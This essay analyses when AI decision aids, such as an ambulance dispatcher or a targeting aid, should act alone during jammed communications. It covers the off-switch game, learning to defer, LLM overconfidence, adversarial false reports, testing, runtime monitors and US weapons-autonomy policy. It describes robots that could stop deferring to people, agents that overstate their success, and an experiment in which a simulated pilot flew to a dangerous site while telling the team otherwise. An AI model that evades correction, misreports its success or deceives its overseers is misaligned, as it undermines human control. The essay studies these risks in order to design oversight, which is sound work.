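The oldest version of the rule comes from machines that sort inputs into classes, such as printed letters. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) works out when such a machine should decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes a form of the rule in which the machine should abstain when its expected loss from answering is greater than a fixed penalty for rejecting the case. The act-or-wait rule replaces that penalty with *pB*(1 − *D*), the expected benefit lost by waiting.

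Chow's rule requires a known penalty for not answering. In a sorting office, the penalty might be a clerk's wages for reading the unclear letters. If the clerk has gone home, a rejected letter waits until morning and the penalty is higher. The penalty also rises when a decision aid loses its link to the person who would decide, and it then depends on how long the outage lasts.

Learning to defer adds a model of the person who receives the difficult cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that gives answers together with a rejector that chooses which cases go to an expert. Training requires only examples of the expert's past decisions. The rejector can therefore learn to refer cases that the expert handles better, even if the classifier is fairly confident about them.

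This assumes that the expert is available and still decides as in the examples. If the link is cut, the classifier has to work without the expert, and it may be weak on the cases it learned to pass to the expert. The designer would need to train or test a separate version of the aid for working alone.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to a degraded link, in which questions to the expert wait in a queue. The system weighs the expected loss from a language model's mistake against the total loss from asking the expert, including the delay each new question causes for later ones. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer and gives the model's answer. That is tolerable for the maths and medical exam questions used in the study, but a command aid also needs the option of doing nothing.

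An outage can delay decisions even after it ends, because proposals queue up for the commander. If 12 have piled up and the commander needs two minutes for each, the last decision comes 24 minutes after contact returns. The aid should include that delay when it estimates how much of a proposal's benefit would remain if it waited for the commander. It could also withdraw proposals that are no longer worth carrying out, which would shorten the wait for the others.

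Saketos and colleagues' system learns how reliable the model is only from the expert's answers to questions it sends. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on one kind of question, it stops sending those questions to the expert and cannot correct the estimate. Their remedy is to assume low accuracy until enough expert answers show otherwise. A decision aid that loses contact with the expert gets no such answers, so it should keep the cautious estimate it had when the link failed.

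### Taking control back from a silent person

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) examines the problem of people failing to answer, using a system that ran for more than six months at the University of Southern California. The system's software assistants arranged meetings for a research group. An assistant could decide whether its user would attend, ask the user, or postpone the meeting.

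An early version of the software sometimes waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then made it act alone after five minutes without an answer, which ended the waiting but forced it to make decisions it wasn't good enough to make. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake when the time ran out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

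Their replacement planned a sequence of transfers, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time, asking again and finally deciding alone. It chose the sequence based on the quality of each party's decisions, how likely a reply was over time and the harm caused by delay. Under their model, the software should eventually take control back if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the improvement a person's answer would bring.

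If the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from delay doesn't accelerate, the algorithm should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. This agrees with the earlier result that a timeout doesn't help when benefits decay steadily. In the meeting system, delay became increasingly harmful as people gathered in the room, so most of the best sequences ended with the software deciding.

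The model assumes the designers know roughly how quickly people reply. Users averaged five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. An enemy can change these times by jamming, which makes such figures unreliable. The software also cannot postpone anything unless it can reach the rest of the team. The ambulance aid can still prompt a medic beside a patient to slow the bleeding, which gains time in the same way. If this halved the decay rate, the threshold for the dangerous road in a three-hour outage would rise from 0.84 to 0.87.

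Scerri and colleagues include the team because a decision that looks right on its own can conflict with a teammate's. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, a US Army research project, give the example of two friendly tanks approaching the same gap. If their link fails, a tank that goes through may collide with the other or come under its fire. Each tank's *p* then depends on what the other decides, but they cannot share their decisions.

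### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, covers the same choice in its theory of whether machines would let people switch them off. In it, a robot tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

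They prove that waiting is never worse if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot also believes the action could turn out either good or bad. With the ambulance values and *p* at 0.9, acting is worth 5 units, while waiting is worth 9 if the delay does no harm. The person allows the good actions and prevents the bad ones, so the robot gains by keeping its off switch.

The act-or-wait rule gives the same result when *D* is 1, which means that waiting loses nothing. The required odds are then infinite, so no level of confidence justifies acting alone. The game's argument for deferring to people therefore depends on their answering in time.

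It also depends on the quality of the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a person who makes some mistakes, and a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, they calculate the advantage of waiting as:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its true value rises. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting, but only if the person's answer depends on whether the action is good.

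If a link never returns, no answer arrives, so the first term is zero. Without approval, Pr(C) is 1 for an action that looks worthwhile, and waiting loses the action's whole expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a shutdown that ignores the action's value to a lightning strike. In the game, a person who leaves the robot on gives it evidence that the action is good. Silence on a jammed radio gives no such evidence, and the aid shouldn't treat it as consent or refusal.

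Later work relaxes the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines irrational people and describes the need to balance the robot's uncertainty, since a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer and one that is too uncertain is inefficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online essay, shows that the robot can stop deferring after small changes to the assumptions that the game happens once, the person is rational and asking carries no penalty.

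*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and a machine that have different information. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system. The AI assistant has information only about which system its code was written for. Code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new system crashes a computer running the old one.

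| Computer's system | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks without revealing which code it has, the person's best reply is to let it run the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act alone, even though the person is rational and asking carries no penalty.

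Information is divided in the same way between the commander and the ambulance aid. The aid has the casualty reports, and the commander has the news about roads. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Before a planned radio silence, the commander should therefore send the aid everything known about the roads, even if none of it affects a current journey. The aid will still lack any news that arrives later.

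### Losses that resist pricing

The rule requires *B* and *L* to be measured on the same scale. Horvitz and Rutledge obtained such a scale for emergency medicine by asking people to imagine a treatment that would either cure them at once or kill them painlessly. They measured the harm of a delay as the chance of death at which a person had no preference between this gamble and ordinary treatment after that delay. The unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

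That question works for a patient thinking about their own life. A commander has to weigh a patient's life against a driver's, and in other decisions has to consider civilians, allied troops or the risk of a wider war. Hung and colleagues point out that existing AI methods work when people can easily measure the value of an outcome. In war games, actions interact across places, times and players, so it is hard to connect a decision with its eventual result.

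The commander may not need an exact figure for *L*, though. With *p* at 0.9 and a three-hour average outage, the aid should go unless *L* is more than 67.5 units, so the commander only has to judge whether a wrong journey would be more than about seven times as bad as a right one would be good. If the answer is clear, the rule is useful despite the rough values. If the commander can't say, the aid should probably leave the decision to a person.

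### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

The rule also requires calibrated confidence. When the aid is 95% confident about a journey, it should be right 95 times in 100. Suppose it is right only 80 times. In the short outage, it would still send an ambulance down the dangerous road, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.94. The journey would be worth nothing on average, while waiting would be worth 6 units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that overconfidence makes a machine difficult to correct, while underconfidence makes it ineffective.

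An aid might rely on a language model to interpret spoken reports or judge whether a road is safe, but recent tests of such models' confidence are discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 prediction-market questions about events settled after the models' training. All five were overconfident, and only one did better than a forecast based on how often such events happen.

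Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can be much worse calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time and succeeded 22%. In the ambulance example, a stated confidence of 0.77 would clear both thresholds for a wasted trip even if the true probability were 0.22, which clears neither. Asking the agents to look for faults in their work gave the best calibration of the methods tried.

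*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of tasks, under all three methods tested. The calibration error, the average gap between the two, ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. A decision aid with this pattern would act alone in hard cases that it should leave to the commander, and hold back in easy ones. Applying the same correction to all its confidence figures would make one of those errors worse.

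*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports some better results. It tested 15 models on 200 private questions, and two beat the human tester on a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. More reasoning generally improved calibration in this test but worsened it in the prediction-market test, perhaps because *ConfidenceBench* uses multiple-choice questions. Judging whether a road will stay open is more like forecasting than answering multiple-choice questions.

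Training can make a model's confidence more reliable, but not dependable in every situation. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on two other sets of questions, but found that unfamiliar material remained difficult. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't hold once the data changes. The method still cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, but one variant that worked well on familiar data did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities when moved between sets of maths problems.

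An aid that acts on its own only when communications fail does so in the conditions where its stated confidence has the least support. Its record of right and wrong proposals comes mostly from days when the radio worked, but jamming tends to come with an attack, when roads close, casualties move and reports are confused. A designer could keep a separate record of the aid's proposals during outages, and require a higher stated confidence before it acts until that record is long enough to trust.

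Buyers may find little public information on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and argues that too few developers measure calibration. Two models can each be right 90% of the time, but only one may report lower confidence in the answers it gets wrong.

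### An enemy who cuts the link on purpose

A longer outage lowers the threshold, so an enemy with a jammer can influence when the aid acts. The derivation doesn't account for this because it treats outages as accidents. At 90% confidence, the aid sends the ambulance down the dangerous road in a long outage but not in a short one. An enemy waiting beside that road could send a false casualty report, then jam the radio so that the commander couldn't correct it.

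A few planted reports can change the decision. Suppose the aid's 90% confidence is accurate when no enemy interferes, and every planted report makes the journey wrong. When outages average three hours, waiting is better than taking the dangerous road if more than about 6% of the reports are planted. For a journey that risks only a wasted trip, the threshold is 56%. Independent action is therefore much harder to exploit when the possible loss is small.

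Hung and colleagues describe a similar deception in their war game. Soldiers fire through one gap in a wall so that the opponent's software predicts an attack there, while tanks go through another. An enemy who knew an aid's threshold could choose which evidence to supply as well as when to cut the link.

If the aid always waited, an enemy could stop every ambulance and delay treatment by jamming the link, without falsifying anything. With an average outage of three hours, a journey that is 90% likely to be right would be worth only 2.25 units, compared with 9 with a working link.

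One defence is to hold the threshold for dangerous actions at 0.94 however long the silence lasts, so that the enemy gains nothing by prolonging the jamming. In a genuine three-hour outage, the fixed threshold loses 2.75 units for each journey that is 90% likely to be right. The aid could also require evidence that is harder to fake, such as the account of a driver who has just come from the northern point. A second radio message wouldn't be enough if the enemy could have sent both.

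### Fixed prohibitions

For some actions, a fixed prohibition is better than a threshold. Suppose a mistake would do 10,000 units of harm, a thousand times the benefit of a right action. In the three-hour outage, the aid's probability of being right would need to exceed 99.92% before it acted. To show with 95% confidence that it was right that often, its designers would need about 4,000 comparable decisions without a mistake. Few military decisions repeat that often in similar conditions, so nobody could know whether the aid met the standard.

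A prohibition doesn't depend on the aid's confidence or on the value assigned to the loss, and an enemy can't weaken it by jamming. Scerri and colleagues learned from their meeting system that users wanted such limits, so they added constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions, whatever the calculation recommended.

The objection to a prohibition is that people can also die when the algorithm does not act. Prohibiting action amounts to treating the possible loss as infinite and the harm from waiting as irrelevant. In the earlier example of the bridge, six people got no ambulance because the aid could send vehicles only to places on its list. The objection is stronger in air defence. If a missile will strike in a minute and outages average 20 minutes, there is only about a 5% chance that the commander will be back in contact in time to approve an interception.

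But even when waiting is very harmful, the aid's identification is no more reliable. Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as stopping a missile is good. The aid should then fire only if *p* is above 0.51. In the earlier Patriot illustration, only nine of the 50 alarms were real missiles, so *p* is 0.18 and the aid should hold its fire even with no commander to ask.

The objection is strongest when good evidence supports a high *p* and the loss is limited, as with an ambulance on a safe road. In such cases, a prohibition would do more harm than it prevented. For an action whose possible loss is very large or has not been estimated, the commander could keep the prohibition but let a named person on the spot, such as the senior medic, lift it for a single case. A machine with nobody beside it would still have to refrain, and the commander should weigh the likely harm from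 its inaction before sending it out alone.

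## Testing the team with its links cut

An aid that follows its delegation and a commander who decides sensibly can still fail as a team when the link goes down. In the 2017 MQ-9 crash, for example, the crew and the aircraft were working from different emergency plans, and separate tests of each would probably have found nothing wrong.

Barton and Chuprevich argue that adding AI to a team does not ensure success, because performance can depend on how the team is organised and how its members behave. A test of the ambulance team therefore has to include the commander, medics, drivers and software, and the testers have to deliberately cut the links between them.

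### A test matrix

Chan and colleagues propose testing first on an undamaged network, then under each kind of degradation, then again with countermeasures such as a PACE plan. Their first case is a platoon commander asking for artillery fire. Later cases add other services, allied nations and larger networks.

For the ambulances, the testers could vary five things.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
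| Type of link failure | Delay, low capacity, intermittency, one-way loss, falsified messages, total loss |
| Duration | Two minutes, one hour, five hours |
| Moment of onset | With every vehicle parked, with an order on its way, halfway through a briefing |
| Quality of data | Current, 40 minutes old, false |
| Unforeseen event | None, or a surprise such as a collection point moving |

The delegation expires after four hours, so the five-hour outage would reveal that nobody at the post is authorized to send an ambulance after that. Someone outside the design team should choose the surprises and keep them secret. Each surprise works only once, because the designers will then write a rule for it.

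The table gives 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 324, combinations. Software can run them all in simulation, but few crews can work through hundreds of outages. Eighteen well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of settings, such as one-way loss with false data. They can still miss a fault that appears only when three settings occur together, so the testers should add the combinations that worry them most.

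Each result needs to be compared with three others. In the first, people work alone through the same outage, using paper and whatever radio still works. In the second, the algorithm dispatches alone, without a medic or commander. In the third, the team faces the same data and surprises with every link working.

In a hypothetical trial, the connected team collects nine of ten patients in time, the cut-off team seven, people alone six, and the algorithm alone seven. Two fewer patients are collected because of the outage, but the algorithm is still worth having because people alone do worse. Only the algorithm-alone runs show that the medic adds nothing to the number collected. This may be because the software gives the medic nothing useful to decide.

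### Scoring the team

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Decision quality | Experienced commanders with all the facts judge each decision without being told who or what made it |
| Time | Minutes from a casualty report to an ambulance's departure |
| Actions outside the delegation | Dispatches in the log that the delegation did not permit |
| Missed opportunities | Cases in which a permitted journey would have helped but no ambulance left |
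| False declarations of a lost link | Number per hour of working link, along with the delay in recognising real outages |
| Commander's accuracy | Share of correct answers about what the algorithm did during the outage |

An aid that never sends an ambulance stays within its delegation but misses every opportunity to help. A good score on both measures can still hide a failure. In the earlier bridge case, the aid took no forbidden action and missed no permitted journey that would have helped, but six people got no ambulance. That failure would show up only in the judgement of decision quality.

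To measure the commander's accuracy, the testers should pause the exercise when the link returns. They should ask the commander where each ambulance is, who is still waiting and which journeys the aid ordered, once before any briefing and again after it. If the commander gets five of eight answers right before the briefing and seven after it, the briefing has helped but left one mistake. The testers should check whether that mistake would have changed the commander's next order.

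The US Army has looked for similar measures for crews that direct robotic combat vehicles. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, suggest ways to track a whole team's awareness, trust, workload and resilience from its interactions. They had no working vehicles or experienced robot crews to study, and say the measures still need empirical tests.

### Teams with a synthetic pilot

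The closest experiments to this kind of test come from Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Nancy Cooke, who summarise three of them in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019). Students worked in teams of three to photograph targets from a simulated drone. A navigator supplied the route, a pilot flew and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text, and the pilot was, or appeared to be, software.

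In the first experiment, 20 teams flew five 40-minute missions. Every pilot was an ordinary participant, but the researchers told the other two members of ten teams that their pilot was synthetic. Those teams liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload, but they planned less and were less efficient at getting good photographs. Their belief about the pilot changed how they worked, which a test of the pilot alone could not have revealed.

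In the second experiment, the pilot was real software in ten of the 30 teams, an ordinary participant in another ten, and in the last ten a trained experimenter who asked teammates for information at the right moments. Teams with the software matched the ordinary teams on overall performance and on overcoming unexpected problems, but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter did best on all three measures. The software could communicate and do its own job, but it did not anticipate its teammates' needs in time.

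The third experiment introduced failures. Twenty teams flew ten missions with an experimenter who imitated the limited software pilot. In automation failures, a display lost information for a set period. In autonomy failures, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate a need. In a simulated cyber-attack near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew to a dangerous site while telling the team otherwise. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 22 teams and adds that harder and easier failures had different time limits.

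The teams overcame more automation failures as the missions went on, but fewer autonomy failures, and they handled the cyber-attack poorly. Experience apparently helped them with missing information more than with a teammate that behaved wrongly. The experiment had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a team with a human pilot would have done better.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke also measured how regularly each team's pattern of messages repeated. They argue that teams do best when their communication is neither too rigid nor too erratic. The evidence from the third experiment is confusing, because they describe a successful team's communication as more rigid than an unsuccessful team's, although they measured 48% repetition for the successful team and 54% for the other.

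The successful team's members sent more messages during every failure, including the cyber-attack. Teams can't do this during a communications outage. The experiment never cut the text link, so it is better evidence about working with a faulty algorithm than about losing contact with one.

People may also talk less to a machine when they most need to. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that communication rose slightly with difficulty in all-human teams but fell in teams with an AI member. An outage test should start from a difficult task, because a team that is already talking less may take longer to notice that the link has failed.

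A more recent study, *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), approximated limited communications by forbidding players to speak. One or two people played a game with an AI agent and had to infer its intentions from its actions. The game waited for every player before moving on, so the agent couldn't win by acting faster. Both rules make the study a cleaner test of coordination without words, but an ambulance commander who has lost the radio can't watch the vehicles or pause the emergency.

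### Organisations with damaged networks

NATO researchers have studied larger groups with ELICIT, a computer exercise in which participants share scattered clues to identify the details of a fictional terrorist attack. *C2 Agility* (Alberts, 2015) reports seven matched pairs of trials with people. One trial in each pair used a hierarchy, and the other used an "edge" organisation, in which information is widely available and members work out among themselves who decides what. The edge groups averaged 0.193 for correctness and the hierarchies 0.025. Both did badly, and the task rewarded sharing clues, so this is limited evidence against hierarchies in general.

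The experiments on damaged networks mostly used software agents instead of people. Researchers in five NATO countries ran six simulations: three versions of ELICIT, a British land operation, an Italian anti-piracy patrol and a Canadian model of a failing state. They compared up to five ways of organising command, ranging from separate organisations that share nothing to the edge organisation. One version of ELICIT broke one or two network links, and another dropped 10% or 20% of messages.

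The researchers defined an organisation's agility as the share of circumstances in which it succeeded. In the Canadian model, organisations that only avoided getting in one another's way succeeded in 27 of 54 circumstances, for a score of 0.50. Alberts reports that more networked organisations were more agile overall, though simpler arrangements suited some circumstances. Manso found in ELICIT runs that an intermediate arrangement, with limited coordination, achieved the most for the effort.

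Bernier, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space*, examined why the networked organisations did better. They had expected these organisations to stay closer to their intended way of working when conditions got worse, but found no significant difference. They then compared who had the right to decide in each organisation, how much its members interacted and how widely information spread. Together these three features explained about half of the variation in agility. Decision rights were the strongest predictor and the only one with a clear effect.

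This is encouraging for delegation, because a commander can grant decision rights before an outage and jamming can't remove them. But the analysis had only 21 data points, and each organisation's decision rights came with different patterns of interaction and information, so the effect of decision rights alone is hard to isolate. Bernier and colleagues also warn that fixed decision rights may become inappropriate as information and interaction change, as they could for a medic who hasn't heard about the road closure.

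These simulations support giving people at the post some authority in advance. They don't show how a commander and a decision aid would behave with their links cut, because the simulated agents followed rules and most of the networks still partly worked. NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* drew on retrospective case studies as well as the simulations, but neither can replace a trial with the actual team.

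### Decision aids under jamming

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to give results for a commander working with a decision aid under jamming. The Air Force's DASH and MASH releases don't mention cut links, and in the DARPA challenges the degraded links were to robots rather than to a commander's decision aid. Breaking Defense cites Ohlund as saying that none of the six AI tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. The Air Force intends to build such tools into a larger command system, which will need its own tests because joining the tools creates new links that can fail.

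The 2026 African Lion exercise in Morocco would have suited an outage test, because an operations centre in Agadir used Palantir's software to direct forces hundreds of miles away. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an American officer says the staff made one decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target. The report mentions no jamming, and one officer's comparison isn't a controlled test. Repeating the decision with the link to Agadir cut would have shown how much of the speed depended on that link.

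### How much 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the testers run 300 simulated outages and the ambulance aid never takes a forbidden action. If the true rate of forbidden actions is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of 0.99%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the rate of forbidden actions. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and below one in 10,000 about 30,000. A single forbidden action in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would then need about 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

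Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often outages happen. If 50 medical posts each have two outages a day, a 1% rate means one forbidden action a day. The 1% figure also applies only to the average across the tests. If the testers divide about 300 runs among the 18 selected combinations, each gets about 17. Even if none of those 17 runs includes a forbidden action, they support only an upper limit of 16% for that combination.

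Repeated attempts weaken the result further. An aid with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its designers make ten rounds of changes that don't affect the rate and test each version on 300 new runs, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The testers should therefore report every round, including those the aid failed.

### Why simulated runs overstate the evidence

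Simulated runs are seldom independent. A tester might write ten scenarios and run each 30 times with small random changes. If the aid handles a closed road correctly once, it will probably do so in the other 29 runs. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario and ρ measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of 0.2, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 7%. If every repeat of a scenario gives the same result, the 300 runs are equivalent to only ten, and the limit is 26%. Running new scenarios is therefore much more useful than repeating old ones.

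The test runs may also fail to represent the outages the team will face. Suppose the aid takes a forbidden action in 0.1% of ordinary outages, but in 20% of those that end with a falsified message. If only 2% of the test runs end that way, the aid will take a forbidden action in about 0.5% of runs on average, and it has a 22% chance of passing all 300. An enemy who learns of the weakness can send a falsified message in every outage, raising the rate to 20%.

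The testers should have a separate team play the enemy and search for failures. This team's results can show the designers which cases to fix, but they can't provide an average failure rate, because the team picks the hardest cases on purpose. The testers can estimate that rate from other runs chosen to resemble ordinary use.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a small, separate program that checks each action just before it takes effect and blocks any that breaks a rule. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a related design, in which a simple, reliable controller takes over if a complex one leads the system towards an unsafe state.

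For the ambulances, the monitor would check five things: how many vehicles are at the post, where the next one is going, whether the casualty report is recent enough, whether the delegation is in force, and whether the driver has turned back. With zero to three vehicles, three kinds of destination, and a yes or no for each of the other three, there are 96 combinations. The designers can test every one, which they could not do for the whole aid.

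The monitor relies on accurate inputs, so it will accept a false time in a casualty report. It would also have allowed the two ambulances to go to the abandoned northern point, because that journey broke no rule. If the aid attempts a forbidden action in 1% of outages and the monitor misses 1% of those attempts, a forbidden action should get through in one outage in 10,000. But this assumes that the aid and the monitor fail independently, and a false time could cause both to fail.

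A monitor can also cause harm by blocking a journey that should go ahead. It should show the medic which rule stopped the journey, and the testers should count wrongly blocked journeys as missed opportunities. The monitor can also watch for conditions the tests never covered, such as twice as many casualty reports in an hour as in any trial. The safest response then is probably to limit the aid to giving advice, provided the medic has permission to act on it.

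### Staged fielding

Staged fielding provides evidence from real use that simulation can't, and helps find faults before the first real outage. The commander gives the aid more freedom as its record grows. At first, the commander makes every decision and the aid only records what it would have done. The aid then dispatches ambulances on safe roads with the radio working, so that the commander can call them back. Next, the commander stops communicating for ten minutes during exercises, with a safety officer on a separate link. The aid acts alone in real outages only after these stages, beginning with journeys that risk no more than a wasted trip.

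The first stage shows only the results of the commander's decisions. If the aid would have sent an ambulance north but the commander sends it south, the testers don't learn how the northern journey would have gone. They can ask experienced commanders to judge the aid's choice afterwards, or try it in an exercise.

Staged fielding is also slow. A post with five outages a week would need 60 weeks to collect 300. Twenty posts could collect them in three weeks, but one jammer might cut off all 20 at once, and those 20 outages would be closer to one test than to 20. A software update can make earlier results irrelevant. After each update, the designers should rerun the situations in which the aid failed before, and the commander should move the aid back a stage until the new version has its own record.

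## Approving the system and assigning responsibility

Tests can show what an aid does in an outage, but someone has to decide whether that is acceptable and answer for it afterwards. In the United States, the route to approval depends largely on whether the Pentagon counts the system as a weapon. An aircraft that picks its own targets may need approval from three very senior officials, while software that recommends targets to a person or sends out ambulances may not need approval from any of them.

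### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define.

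Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing includes likely enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, so a software update that changed how it behaves after losing communications could require one.

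Some weapons are exempt from the senior review and go through ordinary procurement. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships by shooting at incoming equipment rather than people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to networked defences, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. The supervisor of such a weapon depends on a communications link, and if the link fails, the weapon no longer has the supervision that the exemption requires.

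The directive's definitions partly address this. A supervised weapon must let operators stop an engagement even when the weapon system fails, and the directive lists "communications degradation" as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, the weapon therefore needs a second link or has to stop itself. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so it is hard to know whether officials read the definitions that way.

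### What the directive requires in an outage

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) restricted what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could do if communications were degraded or lost. They could not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. A drone could finish its attack on the tank its operator had chosen, but it could not switch to another. The 2023 version omits the sentence containing this rule.

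| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New targets after a lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not engage them | No specific rule; a weapon with an autonomous mode can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
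| Degraded communications | A possible cause of failure | A possible cause of failure |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |
| Systems that are not weapons | Not on the list of exclusions | Excluded |

The 2012 sentence was not absolute, because it was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, and another paragraph let senior officials approve weapons that did not meet those conditions. The 2023 version has a similar effect by different means. A drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption applies. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, states that the core of the policy is unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate,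 also found no radical change.

But engineers could test compliance with the old sentence by cutting the link and checking whether the weapon engaged a new target. The 2023 exemption depends on the modes in which a weapon is "intended" to function, and a weapon can engage a new target in an outage even if nobody intended it to. Testers would probably still look for this under the general duty to minimise failures, but they no longer have an explicit instruction to do so.

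The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the policy stricter. A weapon with a dead radio can seek an operator's input by sending a message that nobody receives, but it can't obtain an answer, so it has to stop if it can no longer complete the engagement within its limits. Losing the link doesn't by itself trigger this rule, because it doesn't breach a limit on time or area. An approved autonomous weapon may therefore continue through an outage as long as it stays within those limits.

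The 2023 version adds that minimising failure means keeping the risk of unintended engagements acceptable while the weapon still does its job, not "never engaging targets". A weapon that always stopped when jammed would have few unintended engagements but would be easy to defeat. The directive leaves this trade-off to the officials who review each weapon.

### Decision aids outside the directive

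The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems", so it does not cover the ambulance aid. A targeting aid is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking those already selected. These functions are clearly part of a weapon system when built into a missile launcher, but the Pentagon can treat them as an information system when they run on a separate computer at headquarters.

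*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would subject that software to review, but it could also bring a large amount of ordinary software into a slow process, including mapping programs that contribute to many strikes without choosing any of them. A reasonable rule would cover only software whose output determines which target a commander considers or which one a weapon attacks.

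The current text does cover the case described earlier, in which a commander lets a targeting aid send its recommendations to a weapon as orders. Senior commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a system in this way without the required approval. A commander therefore may not create an autonomous weapon just by writing an order that delegates decisions to the system during an outage.

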